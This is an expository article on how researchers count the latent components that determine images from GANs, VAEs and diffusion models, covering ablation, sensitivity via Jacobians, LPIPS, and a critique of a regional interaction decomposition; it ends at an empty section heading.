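# How few latent components determine the output of image generative models

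## What a latent component is and how its influence is counted

An image generative model is a neural network trained on a large collection of images to produce new ones. It starts from an input code or random noise and computes each image through a series of layers. The values that each layer passes to the next are called activations. To explain how a model works, researchers split these hidden numbers, both inputs and activations, into parts called *latent components* and test which ones matter. Several research groups have found that a small share of the components accounts for most of what appears in the image. If they are right, a short list of components might explain how the model produced a particular image.

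How much the finding means depends on what the researchers split into components, what they did to those components, and how they compared the images before and after. Different choices can give a count of ten components or a hundred and fifty for the same network.

### From a code or noise to an image

The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) is a function $G$ that maps a code $z$, a list of random numbers, to an image $G(z)$ in one pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator's weights change until that becomes hard. The codes are short compared with the images. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) analysed a version of BigGAN whose code has 256 numbers, 128 for noise and 128 for the class of object. StyleGAN, a family of GANs often trained on faces, converts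 a 512-number code in a space called Z into a 512-number code in a space called W. The W code then adjusts the feature maps inside the layers that build the image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two halves. The encoder turns a picture into a distribution over codes, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, give the training objective as a lower bound on the probability of a picture $x$:

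$$\log p(x) \ge R(x) - D_{KL}(q_x\,\|\,\pi).$$

Here $q_x$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the picture, and $\pi$ is a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution. $R(x)$ is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the picture when the code comes from $q_x$, so it rewards the decoder for rebuilding the picture from its code. The $D_{KL}$ term is a penalty that grows as $q_x$ departs from the prior. The penalty makes generation possible because codes drawn from the prior then resemble those the decoder trained on.

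*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how diffusion models work. The designer specifies a process that gradually corrupts images with noise, and the network learns to reverse it. Each pass that turns a noisier image into a less noisy one is a *denoising step*. Early steps form the coarse structure, and later steps add detail. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), two formulations dominate current text-to-image models, diffusion and its close relative flow matching. Both operate on the codes of a VAE, whose decoder turns them into the visible image at the end.

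In flow matching, the noisy code $z_t = (1-\sigma_t)z_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$ is a mixture of the clean code $z_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$. The network learns to predict the difference $v = \epsilon - z_0$. Subtracting $\sigma_t v$ from $z_t$ gives $z_0$ when the prediction is perfect, so a researcher can decode a preview of the final image at any step.

A GAN or a VAE decoder computes its intermediate activations, the values passed between layers, once per picture. A diffusion model computes them again at every denoising step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoises with a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through encoder blocks to a small middle block and then enlarges it through decoder blocks. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded a single layer in the middle block. That layer outputs 1,280 values at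 each position on an 8-by-8 grid, or about four million values per picture over the 50 steps of their sampler.

Other generators replace the U-Net with a transformer. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1, whose transformer has 57 blocks and, at the resolution they used, 1,024 image positions. So locating a component inside a diffusion model requires a layer, a position and a denoising step. Counting the same component separately at every position inflates the total. When Mazur and colleagues merged positions in their attribution graphs, which map how components feed into one another, the number of entries for components that act on the image fell about tenfold.

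### The parts that researchers count

The simplest component is a coordinate of the input code, such as one of the 256 numbers in BigGAN's code. A direction is a fixed combination of coordinates, and moving along it changes all of them together in set proportions.

Counting coordinates and counting directions can give very different results. Suppose a generator's image depends only on the sum of its 256 input numbers. Changing any one coordinate changes the image, so all 256 coordinates matter. But only the direction that raises every coordinate equally matters, because moving along any of the 255 directions perpendicular to it leaves the image the same. Both counts are correct, but they are based on different ways of dividing the same code into components.

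Units, channels and attention heads are convenient components because they exist in the network before anyone analyses it. A unit is a single value in a layer, and a channel is a map of one such value across all positions in the image. An attention head is one of several parallel mechanisms in a transformer layer, and it moves information between positions according to its own learned weights. However, a single unit doesn't necessarily do one recognisable job.

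Other components are defined by the analysis itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) instead splits an activation by image region, into a baseline plus a sum of components, $f = f_0 + \sum_k \Delta f_k$. Each component is supposed to produce a pattern on its own set of image patches and leave the other patches unchanged.

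### Extracted, active, influential, and needed across many images

Four different numbers go by the name of "how many components", and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

The number of components *extracted* is the size of the list the method produces, and the researcher largely chooses it. In the main experiments of Yeung and colleagues, the dictionary has 3,840 features. An *active* component is one with a non-zero value on a given input. On average, 50 of the 3,840 features are active at each position, taking the sampled denoising steps together. An image has 64 positions, and therefore about 3,200 non-zero entries. These could come from as few as about 50 distinct features, if every position used the same ones, or as many as about 3,200, if no two positions shared any.

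A component is *influential* if removing or changing it alters the image by more than a stated threshold. An active component is not necessarily influential, because later layers may cancel its value or barely respond to it. Conversely, forcing on a feature that is inactive for a picture of a beach may add a cat. This shows what the feature can do, but not that it contributed to the original picture.

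The last number is how many components a generator needs across many images. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a U-Net on ImageNet photographs and averaged each of the 512 channels in its middle block over the image. They estimate that each image occupies a space of roughly 20 to 30 percent of those dimensions, or about 100 to 150 channels, while the dataset as a whole uses all 512.

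Some channels respond to most pictures. Others are more specialized, such as the channels for dog faces and for a bird on a branch that Kadkhodaie and colleagues show. Deleting the dog-face channel would presumably do little to a picture of a bridge, but it would make the network worse at generating dogs. Even pictures of the same class need not share components. Sangari Abiz and colleagues point out that a VAE trained to use few code dimensions per picture may still use different dimensions for two pictures in the same class.

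The estimate of 20 to 30 percent is a soft count. It rests on the normalized participation ratio,

$$PR(a) = \frac{(\sum_i |a_i|)^2}{d\,\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $a$ lists the values of $d$ channels. If all the channels have equal values the ratio is 1, and if a single channel holds everything it is $1/d$. In between, weak channels count for a fraction. The ratio needs no cut-off for what counts as "on". It is also purely a fact about activations: nobody has to remove a channel or generate a picture to compute it.

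### Three ways to measure influence

*Local sensitivity* is the rate at which the image changes when a component changes by a tiny amount. The calculation uses the Jacobian $J$, a table of derivatives with one column for each coordinate of the code and one row for each value that describes the image. After a small step $\delta$ in the code, the squared distance between the old image and the new one is approximately

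$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top H\delta, \qquad H = J^\top J.$$

Wang and Ponce compute $H$ for a range of GANs. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in the code space, and each eigenvalue is the squared rate at which the image changes along its eigenvector. Sorting the eigenvalues therefore ranks the directions by influence. This ranking applies to small steps from the code where $H$ is computed, since the generator may behave differently farther away.

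*Ablation* means setting a component to zero or to its average value and regenerating the image. If a unit's activation is near 5 on every image, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike any in their training, and the damage to the image may be due as much to this unusual input as to the loss of the unit's function. Instead of zero, Chen and colleagues use the average activation over all input codes as their baseline $f_0$, which represents "no information".

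In a diffusion model, the researcher must also choose where and when to intervene, because later steps may restore what was removed at an early step. By default, Mazur and colleagues change a feature at every position and every denoising step, multiplying its activation by a number $\alpha$. A value below 1 weakens the feature, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses its contribution. Adding to a component or scaling it is called *steering*.

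The remaining method keeps a chosen set of components and sets all the others to the baseline. If the model still produces the image, or a specified part of it, the kept components are a *sufficient set*. Chen and colleagues use a similar test. For a chosen group of image patches, they search for the activation closest to the baseline, measured by the sum of absolute differences, that still reproduces those patches to within a small error.

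Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while keeping only a chosen set of components tests whether that set is sufficient. The two tests can disagree in either direction. For example, if a stripe appears only when two components are both present, each is necessary because removing it deletes the stripe, but neither is sufficient alone.

### How different are two images?

All of these measurements end by comparing two pictures, which requires a measure of how much they differ. The simplest is pixel error, usually calculated as the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. A known weakness is that a change can be obvious to the eye but produce only a small pixel error. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with blur.

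Their alternative is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an image distance computed from the activations of a vision network. Both pictures go through the network. At each layer $l$ and position $s$ the activations become vectors of unit length, $u_{l,s}$ for one picture and $v_{l,s}$ for the other, with one entry for each channel $c$. The distance is

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{s}\sum_{c} k_{l,c}^2\,(u_{l,s,c} - v_{l,s,c})^2.$$

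Here $k_{l,c}$ is a weight for each channel and $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer, so the formula averages over positions and sums over channels and layers. Zhang and colleagues tested such distances by showing people an image patch and two distorted versions of it, and asking which was closer to the original. Pixel distance matched the human choices 63.2 percent of the time. Three networks trained to classify images, with no tuning for this task, scored between 67.0 and 68.9 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, and people scored 73.9 percent because they often disagree with each other. Fitting the channel weights to human judgements added between 0.3 and 1.5 points on the outputs of real image-processing methods.

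So LPIPS improves on pixel error, but it is not a good substitute for a human viewer. The patches were also only 64 pixels square, a size Zhang and colleagues chose partly to focus on low-level appearance rather than meaning.

The choice of distance may not greatly affect how the directions in a GAN are ranked. Wang and Ponce recomputed $H$ for three GANs with pixel error and with an older similarity index in place of LPIPS, and the entries of the matrices correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. The scale of the eigenvalues did change, so a fixed cut-off such as "a change of more than 0.1" does not carry over from one distance to another. The agreement was weaker for a GAN that generates audio, where two reasonable distances between sounds gave matrices that correlated at only 0.53.

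Pixel error and LPIPS cannot show whether a hat has vanished. A shift in background shading may change more pixels than the loss of an earring. When the question concerns a concept, researchers use a judge's label. In ten of their experiments, Mazur and colleagues showed annotators pairs of images generated from the same random seed, one with the intervention and one without. The annotators answered a single question from a fixed list of answers, without knowing which image had the intervention. Five of the experiments had three annotators, whose agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71 to 0.80. The other five had one annotator, and a vision-language model labelled all ten as a further rater. Such a label measures only what the question covers, so an intervention that removes the hat but also ruins the face still passes if the question was about the hat.

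### How the threshold sets the count

When the thing to explain is an activation and not a picture, the usual score is *explained variance*. Yeung and colleagues define it as

$$EV = 1 - \frac{SSE}{SST},$$

where $SSE$ adds up the squared differences between the true activations and the reconstructed ones, and $SST$ adds up the squared deviations of the true activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a reconstruction can do worse than that. The part that the chosen components fail to reproduce is the *reconstruction error*. An explained variance of 0.9 is no promise about the picture, since the missing tenth could be the part that draws the eyes.

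Scores like this one can be used to count the smallest number of components that reaches a given share of the total. Suppose four components make squared contributions of 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1 to an output and do not overlap, so that the squares add up to 100. For the same network, the count is one at a threshold of 90 percent, two at 99 percent, and three at 99.9 percent. The participation ratio of these components, computed from the square roots of their squared contributions and multiplied by four, gives a soft count of about 1.9.

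Real generators behave the same way, with larger numbers. In BigGAN's 256-dimensional code space, Wang and Ponce found that 10 directions cover 99 percent of the summed eigenvalues, 53 cover 99.9 percent and 149 cover 99.99 percent. This result can fairly be reported as 10 directions out of 256 or as more than half of all directions, if the threshold is stated.

Applying a cut-off to each component separately is different from applying it to the running total. For example, a thousand components that contribute 0.01 each would all fall below a cut-off of 0.1, though together they make up 10 percent of an output of 100. Squared contributions can be added only when the contributions do not overlap. If two components push the same pixels by equal amounts in opposite directions, each has a large squared contribution, but they cancel out.

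### When two components do the same job

When components are redundant, ablating them one at a time can miss their influence, whatever threshold is used. Suppose components A and B can each produce the same stripe, and the stripe looks the same whether one or both are present. Ablating either one changes nothing because the other still produces the stripe, but ablating both removes it. A study that ablates one component at a time would therefore report that no component influences the stripe. A local sensitivity test may give the same result, since weakening A slightly makes no difference while B is at full strength. A sufficiency test would show that either component alone is enough.

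One remedy is to average. To visualize what a component contributes, Chen and colleagues take the average change in the image when they add it to different sets of the other components. Adding A to nothing draws the whole stripe, and adding it to B draws none of it, so the average credits A with half a stripe and, likewise, B with the other half. Half a stripe is a better summary than zero but still a poor forecast, because no single experiment produces half a stripe. Chen and colleagues ask a good decomposition to meet a stricter standard called consistency, which means that a component adds the same pattern regardless of the other components. A and B are not consistent, because each adds the stripe only when the other is absent.

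A compact, faithful explanation of a generated image has to be short enough for a person to use, reasonably complete, and faithful to the original network. *Completeness* is the share of the quantity being explained that the listed components account for. An explanation is faithful if it predicts what the network does, including when someone intervenes on it. In the stripe example, "A draws the stripe" is as short as an explanation can be, and A alone does reproduce the entire stripe. But this explanation wrongly predicts that the stripe will disappear when A is ablated. "Either A or B draws the stripe" adds one component and gets all four cases right: both present, A alone, B alone, and neither.

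## Splitting a generator's features into regional components

Chen and colleagues look for regional components that do not depend on one another, unlike A and B in the stripe example. The picture would then be a sum of fixed patterns, and a list of those patterns would explain it. Chen and colleagues first posted the method in 2024, with experiments on one GAN, and extended it to four generators in a 2025 revision.

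### Three axioms

Suppose a generator produces a picture $x$, which we divide into patches. Let $N$ be the set of patches under study, $f$ the activation of one layer as the generator produces $x$, and $g$ all the layers after it, so that $g(f) = x$. Chen and colleagues require any split of $f$ into components to meet three conditions.

*Feature completeness* requires $f = f_0 + \sum_k \Delta f_k$ to hold exactly, where $f_0$ is the baseline.

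Under *spatial boundedness*, each component $k$ has an action field $A_k$, the set of patches it may affect. $\mathcal{G}(\Omega)$ is the image produced by adding only the components in a set $\Omega$ to the baseline. For any $\Omega$, adding component $k$ must not change any patch of $\mathcal{G}(\Omega)$ outside $A_k$.

*Consistency*, the standard that A and B fail, fixes the change $\Delta x_k$ that each component makes:

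$$\mathcal{G}(\Omega \cup \{k\}) - \mathcal{G}(\Omega) = \Delta x_k \quad \text{for every } \Omega \text{ that does not contain } k.$$

If all three axioms hold, the picture equals the baseline picture plus the sum of the patterns $\Delta x_k$. The layers after $f$ contain many nonlinear operations, yet they would have to act like addition for every combination of components. A real generator can satisfy the axioms only approximately, so the experiments have to show how good the approximation is.

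Chen and colleagues argue that none of five earlier methods meets all three axioms. For example, GANSpace finds directions for editing a picture but does not account for everything in it, and GAN Dissection finds units tied to objects but does not guarantee that each unit affects only its object's region. The comparison is based on argument, and the earlier methods were designed for other purposes.

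The axioms imply that drawing a set of patches $S$ requires summing only the components whose action fields include at least one patch in $S$. The other components have no effect there. A component with the field {1, 2} is therefore included if patch 1 *or* patch 2 is in $S$, which is why Chen and colleagues call the components OR interactions.

### The smallest activation that draws a patch

The axioms describe the components but give no way of finding them. Chen and colleagues work backwards from the rule. For each set of patches $S$, they search for a *minimal feature* $\hat f_S$. ("Feature" is their word for the whole activation, not for an entry in a dictionary.) It is the activation closest to the baseline that still draws those patches:

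$$\hat f_S = \arg\min_{f_S} \|f_S - f_0\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{region}(S \mid g(f_S)) - \text{region}(S \mid x)\|_2 < \epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, and the other patches can look like anything.

In practice they search a narrower space. They write the candidate as

$$f_S = f_0 + \alpha \odot (f - f_0),$$

where $\alpha$ has one number between 0 and 1 for each element of the activation, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Setting every $\alpha$ to 0 gives the baseline, and setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives the original activation. Gradient descent starts from all zeros and runs for 200 to 500 steps. It raises the elements that help to draw the chosen patches, while the L1 penalty, a charge on the sum of absolute values, holds the rest down. The loss that they print for this step penalises the size of $f_S$ itself and not its distance from $f_0$,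 which comes to the same thing only if the baseline is zero.

The method needs a separate search for every subset of patches. Nine patches have $2^9 = 512$ subsets, and the searches took about half an hour on four graphics cards. A full grid of 36 patches would have about 69 billion subsets.

### From minimal features to components

Suppose there are only two patches and the activation is a single number with a baseline of 0. Drawing patch 1 alone takes an activation of 3, drawing patch 2 alone takes 4, and drawing both takes 5. Since 3 and 4 add up to 7, which is 2 more than 5, the patches must share 2 units of activation. That leaves 1 unit for patch 1 only and 2 units for patch 2 only.

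This is the reasoning behind a Venn diagram with two overlapping circles. The general formula extends it to any number of patches by alternately adding and subtracting minimal features:

$$\Delta f_k = -\sum_{S' \subseteq A_k} (-1)^{|A_k| - |S'|}\, \hat f_{N \setminus S'} .$$

Here $N \setminus S'$ means all the patches except those in $S'$, and $|A_k|$ is the number of patches in the action field. For the two-patch example the formula gives

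$$\Delta f_{\{1\}} = \hat f_{\{1,2\}} - \hat f_{\{2\}} = 5 - 4 = 1,$$
$$\Delta f_{\{2\}} = \hat f_{\{1,2\}} - \hat f_{\{1\}} = 5 - 3 = 2,$$
$$\Delta f_{\{1,2\}} = \hat f_{\{1\}} + \hat f_{\{2\}} - \hat f_{\{1,2\}} - \hat f_{\emptyset} = 3 + 4 - 5 - 0 = 2.$$

The components are 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 5. The rule for drawing patches also holds. Patch 1 requires the first and last components, which sum to 3, and patch 2 requires the second and last, which sum to 4.

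The Venn diagram doesn't work when the overlap is negative. If drawing both patches took 8, the shared component would be $3 + 4 - 8 = -1$. The $-1$ means that drawing the patches together takes 1 more than drawing them separately, and it doesn't correspond to any pattern they share.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where the Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is the part of its payoff that the smaller coalitions within it do not account for. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) applies it to neural networks by treating parts of the input as the players and the network's output score as the payoff. Chen and colleagues use a whole activation instead of the score, and define a coalition by the patches the network has to generate rather than the patches it receives as input.

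### Results that follow from the arithmetic

Chen and colleagues tested four generators. SiD, a single-step diffusion model, and NVAE, a VAE, both produce faces at 64 by 64 pixels. The other two were BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, and a StyleGAN trained on cats. They took activations from one or two layers of each network, cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid, and randomly chose nine patches on the foreground object. They count 512 components per picture, one for each subset of the nine patches, but the empty subset has no action field, so only 511 components have one.

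The proof that the components satisfy completeness is correct as algebra, but it would work for any numbers. If the minimal features 3 and 4 in the two-patch example are replaced with 100 and −7, and the value for both patches stays at 5, the components become 12, −95 and 88, which again sum to 5. Completeness holds even though 100 and −7 are not believable as the smallest activations that draw anything.

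The reason is that the formula is invertible. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sets this out for the closely related AND case, where the dividend is a *Möbius transform*,

$$\mathcal{M}(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |L|} f(x_L),$$

in which $x_L$ is the input with only the variables in $L$ visible. Adding up the terms for all the subsets of a set gives back the value for that set, whatever function the researcher started with. So completeness is no evidence about the generator.

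Even then, the sum is $\hat f_N$, the minimal feature for all the patches in the analysis, and Chen and colleagues' proof simply equates this with $f$. With nine patches out of 36, $\hat f_N$ has to reproduce only a quarter of the picture, so the list of components may be complete for those patches but is not complete for the whole image. In their illustrations, the foreground object appears patch by patch while the background is not drawn.

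The same caution applies to what they call controllable reconstruction. They picked patches one at a time, added all the components whose fields covered each new patch, and found that the patch appeared accurately. But adding every component that touches a set $S$ gives exactly $\hat f_S$, which the search had already tuned to draw those patches. The experiment confirms that the searches worked and that the components were summed correctly, but it would have succeeded equally well if the individual components had no meaning.

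### Where each pattern appears

The arithmetic does not guarantee that components are spatially bounded. To test whether they are, Chen and colleagues chose a patch and added all the components whose fields did not cover it. In the two-patch example, the only such component for patch 1 is the one for patch 2, which has the value 2, so the test is whether patch 1 looks the same at an activation of 2 as it does at 0. The test could fail because no search optimised the activation 2 for anything.

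In BigGAN, adding all the irrelevant components left the target patch essentially unchanged. The paper attributes the faint traces that did appear to small computational errors. The 2025 revision reports the same for StyleGAN and SiD. For the patterns shown, over 97.9 percent of each pattern's strength lies inside its own action field.

This is the strongest result in the study, but part of it probably comes from the architecture. In a convolutional network, the activation is a set of maps laid out like the picture, and a value in one corner mainly affects the nearby part of the image, especially in layers near the output. A method that turns on only the elements needed for certain patches will therefore tend to find components that stay near those patches, even if the network has learned nothing about noses or ears. The 97.9 percent is also easier to reach for a component with a large action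 field, because less of the picture lies outside it.

Consistency is harder to establish. Adding the component for patch 1 can raise the activation from 0 to 1, or from 4 to 5 if the other two are already present. Consistency requires both increases to change the picture in the same way, and whether they do depends entirely on the later layers.

The averaged patterns that Chen and colleagues display cannot show whether the separate changes are consistent. An average can fall inside its action field even when the changes differ a good deal from one another. Testing consistency requires measuring how much the changes vary around their average.

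The later layers may also be unreliable on these inputs. The limits on $\alpha$ keep each element of a minimal feature between its baseline and original activation values, but an arbitrary selection of components has no such limits. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 version that no theory guarantees that the components stay within the range of activations the generator produces from real input codes.

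Redundancy inside the activation causes a further problem. Suppose two elements, $a$ and $b$, can each draw a stripe across both patches and score equally under the search objective. The search for patch 1 might turn on $a$, the search for patch 2 might turn on $b$, and the search for both might turn on $a$. The formula then assigns patch 1 a component that adds $a$ and removes $b$, gives patch 2 nothing, and gives the pair a component that adds $b$. These components add up correctly but reflect arbitrary choices by the optimiser. Starting every search from the same point probably makes this less common, because the searches would tend to select the same element.

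### Thirty components out of 512

Chen and colleagues' closest result to a short explanation used only the largest components. They ranked the components by L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared elements) and tried to match the minimal features with the top 30, about 6 percent of the total. They report a matching error of 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the L2 norm.

This low percentage does not show that the reconstruction is accurate, because the error and the norm are not comparable. The text defines the error as an average absolute difference per element, while the norm is computed over the whole vector and grows with the number of elements. The average absolute value of $D$ numbers is at most their L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{D}$. For a layer with 40,000 elements, $\sqrt{D}$ is 200, so a reconstruction consisting entirely of zeros would have an error of at most 0.5 percent of the norm.

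The paper does not resolve the mismatch, and the figure cannot be read as a relative error. The 30 components may match the minimal features very well, but the figure does not show this. It would be more informative to divide the size of the error vector by the size of $\hat f_S - f_0$. This subtracts the baseline, which a reconstruction with no components already gets right.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether different pictures from the same generator share action fields. They looked for the fields of a picture's 20 strongest components among those of the 100 strongest in other pictures, and found 88.0 percent of them for NVAE and 76.3 percent for SiD. Similar locations are plausible because both models generate faces, in which the eyes and mouth tend to fall in roughly the same places.

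Only about 20 percent of the strongest fields would match if they were drawn at random from the 511, but that baseline is too low, because fields of a certain size might be strong in every picture for purely arithmetical reasons. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* that if each input to the formula has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the interaction for a set of $m$ patches has noise with variance $2^m\sigma^2$. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about $1.4\sigma$ for a single patch and about $22.6\sigma$ for all nine.

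Only 46 of the 511 fields cover seven or more patches. If the errors in the minimal features are large enough, these same 46 could rank in the top 100 for every picture and produce a high match rate without any shared structure. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since all the searches start from the same point, and shared errors partly cancel. But Chen and colleagues list limited precision among the weaknesses of their minimal features. Comparing match rates among fields of the same size would show how much of the agreement is not due to field size.

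### Few elements or few components?

Chen and colleagues conclude that a well-trained network "uses only sparse feature components for image generation". Their evidence is a plot of the absolute values of all the components' elements, sorted from largest to smallest, in which most values are almost zero.

This is sparsity of elements, and it is compatible with a long list of components. For example, an activation with 5,110 elements could be divided so that each of the 511 components has ten elements to itself, all equal in magnitude. Each component would then be zero in 99.8 percent of its elements, and the sorted plot would look extremely sparse. Yet all 511 components would be equally strong, and dropping any of them would lose part of the activation. Chen and colleagues explain that earlier work defined sparsity over interactions with a single value each, and that they moved to elements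 because their interactions are vectors.

The procedure favors near-zero elements because each search starts at the baseline and the L1 penalty discourages large departures from it. An element that doesn't help draw any of the nine chosen patches should stay at the baseline in all 512 searches, which makes it zero in every component. In a layer near the output, this could apply to much of the activation, since the analysis excludes three-quarters of the grid.

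Elements that every patch needs also produce mostly zeros. If an element has the same value in every minimal feature except the empty one, the additions and subtractions cancel in every component but the one that covers all nine patches. So the element contributes one non-zero entry and 510 zeros, however important it is.

The starting point alone does not explain why most elements of the components are near zero. Most were still near zero in the 2024 version, where the search for all nine patches began from the full activation and every other search began from the solution to that search. But a common starting point could favour zeros in either version, because elements that no search changes stay equal across the minimal features and then cancel.

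However, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced StyleGAN's intermediate activation with a random one and applied the same algorithm. The resulting components were dense, with many sizeable elements. This shows that the L1 penalty and the formula do not produce sparse elements for every input, so some property of real activations also matters.

It is less clear what that something is. The search can only scale the difference $f - f_0$, so an element close to the baseline will be close to zero in every component. A random activation may be far from the baseline almost everywhere, while a real one may differ from it in relatively few places. If so, the control would be detecting this simple property of the activation, which doesn't require regional structure. Dividing each component's elements by $f - f_0$ before sorting them would distinguish the two explanations. The control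 is also a single example from one network, which still has its trained weights.

Ren and colleagues studied untrained networks, though these were classifiers. Before training, interactions among a medium number of input parts dominated. Training first removed most of these interactions and strengthened those among a few parts, and later added more complicated ones. In classifiers, at least, the pattern of interactions depends on what the network has learned. The equivalent experiment for image generators would use a generator with random weights.

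The count also depends on the form of the components. An element that switches on when *any* patch in a set is wanted takes up one OR component, while an element that switches on only when *all nine* patches are wanted has a non-zero value in all 511 OR components. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) gives a similar example of an AND of $d$ bits, which is a single term in a system built from ANDs but needs $2^d$ terms in a Fourier system. So a sparse result in one system means that the system suits the function, which may still need many terms in another system.

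### Evidence and criticism from other networks

When a network outputs a single score, researchers can count whole interactions, which avoids the ambiguity about elements. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, did this for image classifiers, language models and a network that classifies 3D shapes. (Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of this paper and the studies by Chen and by Ren.) For the image classifiers, they chose ten patches and recorded the score for every combination of visible and masked patches. They described the scores with AND interactions, which take effect when all the patches in a set are visible, and OR interactions, which take effect when at least one is visible.

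The image and language models have 2,048 possible interactions. The average number with a non-negligible effect ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models tested. Scores reconstructed from only the 100 largest interactions explained 99.7% of the variance, a measure that is clear to interpret, unlike the matching error for the generators.

The interactions came from a fit that minimises the sum of their absolute values, which tends to produce a short list. The fit also had to match the network on every masked input to within a small tolerance, so it could not have produced a short list for a function with no compact description. The group has also proved limits on the number of large interactions under certain conditions, such as average confidence rising as more of the input becomes visible. These proofs concern a single score, so extending them to a generator's minimal features would require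 showing that suitable conditions hold there.

Work from outside the group supports the general finding. *Learning to Understand* (2024) reports that many real-world functions have few important Möbius terms, mostly for small sets of inputs. In several examples, a short list of these terms was up to twice as faithful to the original function as the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values, which give each input a single score. Interactions could therefore plausibly give compact descriptions of many trained networks, and image generators are unlikely to be a complete exception.

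A compact description can still differ from what the network does internally. Ren and colleagues warn that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns, although they argue that their interactions overcome this problem. Zhang, Ren and Lou are more cautious, writing that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

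Their results also cast doubt on choosing components by size. In the image classifiers, positive and negative interactions among the same number of patches largely cancelled, leaving on average only about a quarter of their total absolute strength. If a generator's components cancel in the same way, two of the 30 largest could mostly offset each other and affect the picture less than a smaller component that nothing offsets.

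*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) criticizes interaction scores more directly. Many methods give each pair of inputs one signed number, and people read a positive number as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy. The paper considers three random bits whose label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two bits give no information about the label, but all three determine it. Some standard indices give every pair a score of zero and miss the cooperation. Others give the pairs scores of plus or minus 1/4, which wrongly suggests that a pair is informative without the third bit.

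Aghilar and colleagues note that this is an exact failure in one example, not a proof that such scores fail everywhere. It also does not directly refute Chen and colleagues, whose components are vectors and include every set of three or more patches. But Aghilar and colleagues also point out that the choice of replacement values for missing inputs determines what a score measures, and this does apply to Chen and colleagues' work.

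In the three-bit example, the masking method changes the number of non-zero interactions even when the function and input stay the same. Suppose all three bits equal 1, so the label is 1. If masking a bit sets it to 0, the Möbius formula gives 1 for each single bit, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple, so all seven interactions are non-zero. If masking a bit instead averages over its two possible values, only the triple has a non-zero interaction.

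Chen and colleagues computed the BigGAN baseline in their 2024 version by averaging over pictures from different categories. If they had averaged over pictures of dogs alone, a picture of a dog would have different minimal features and possibly a different number of strong components.

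## How many latent directions visibly change an image

The count of regional components depends on which baseline picture researchers choose. They can avoid that choice by comparing each picture only with its close neighbours, nudging the input code and measuring how fast the image changes in each direction. Wang and Ponce's 2021 counts are for GANs, an older model family than the diffusion and flow-matching models now in use. GANs suit the method because they turn a short code into a picture in a single pass.

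### From an image distance to a ranked list

The method starts with a distance $D$ between images, usually LPIPS. Wang and Ponce carry it back through the generator to get a distance between codes, called a pullback:

$$d(z_1, z_2) = D(G(z_1), G(z_2)).$$

Two codes are close if their pictures look alike, however different their numbers are.

For a small step $\delta$ away from a code, the squared distance between the original and changed images is about $\delta^\top H \delta$, with $H = J^\top J$ as before. With LPIPS, $J$ is the Jacobian of the generator combined with the vision network used to compare the images.

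A code of two numbers is enough to show what $H$ does. Let the "image" be two values, $3z_1 + 3z_2$ and $0.1z_1 - 0.1z_2$. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 9.01 & 8.99 \\ 8.99 & 9.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvector, with eigenvalue 18, raises both numbers equally. The other, with eigenvalue 0.02, raises one number while lowering the other. The eigenvalues are squared rates, so a step of length 1 changes the image by about 4.24 along the first direction and 0.14 along the second. The first direction accounts for 99.89 percent of the eigenvalue sum, enough to reach a 99 percent threshold by itself.

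Ranking directions by eigenvalue shortens the list because eigenvalues measure squared change. The first direction changes the image 30 times as fast as the second, so its eigenvalue is 900 times as large. The directions left out at a 99 percent threshold account for up to 1 percent of the squared change, which is up to 10 percent of the change measured as a distance.

For a real generator, software computes $H$ by differentiating the squared distance twice. This took Wang and Ponce about 70 seconds per code for BigGAN. For longer codes, they used an iterative method that finds only the largest eigenvalues and their directions.

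### Seven directions or 153

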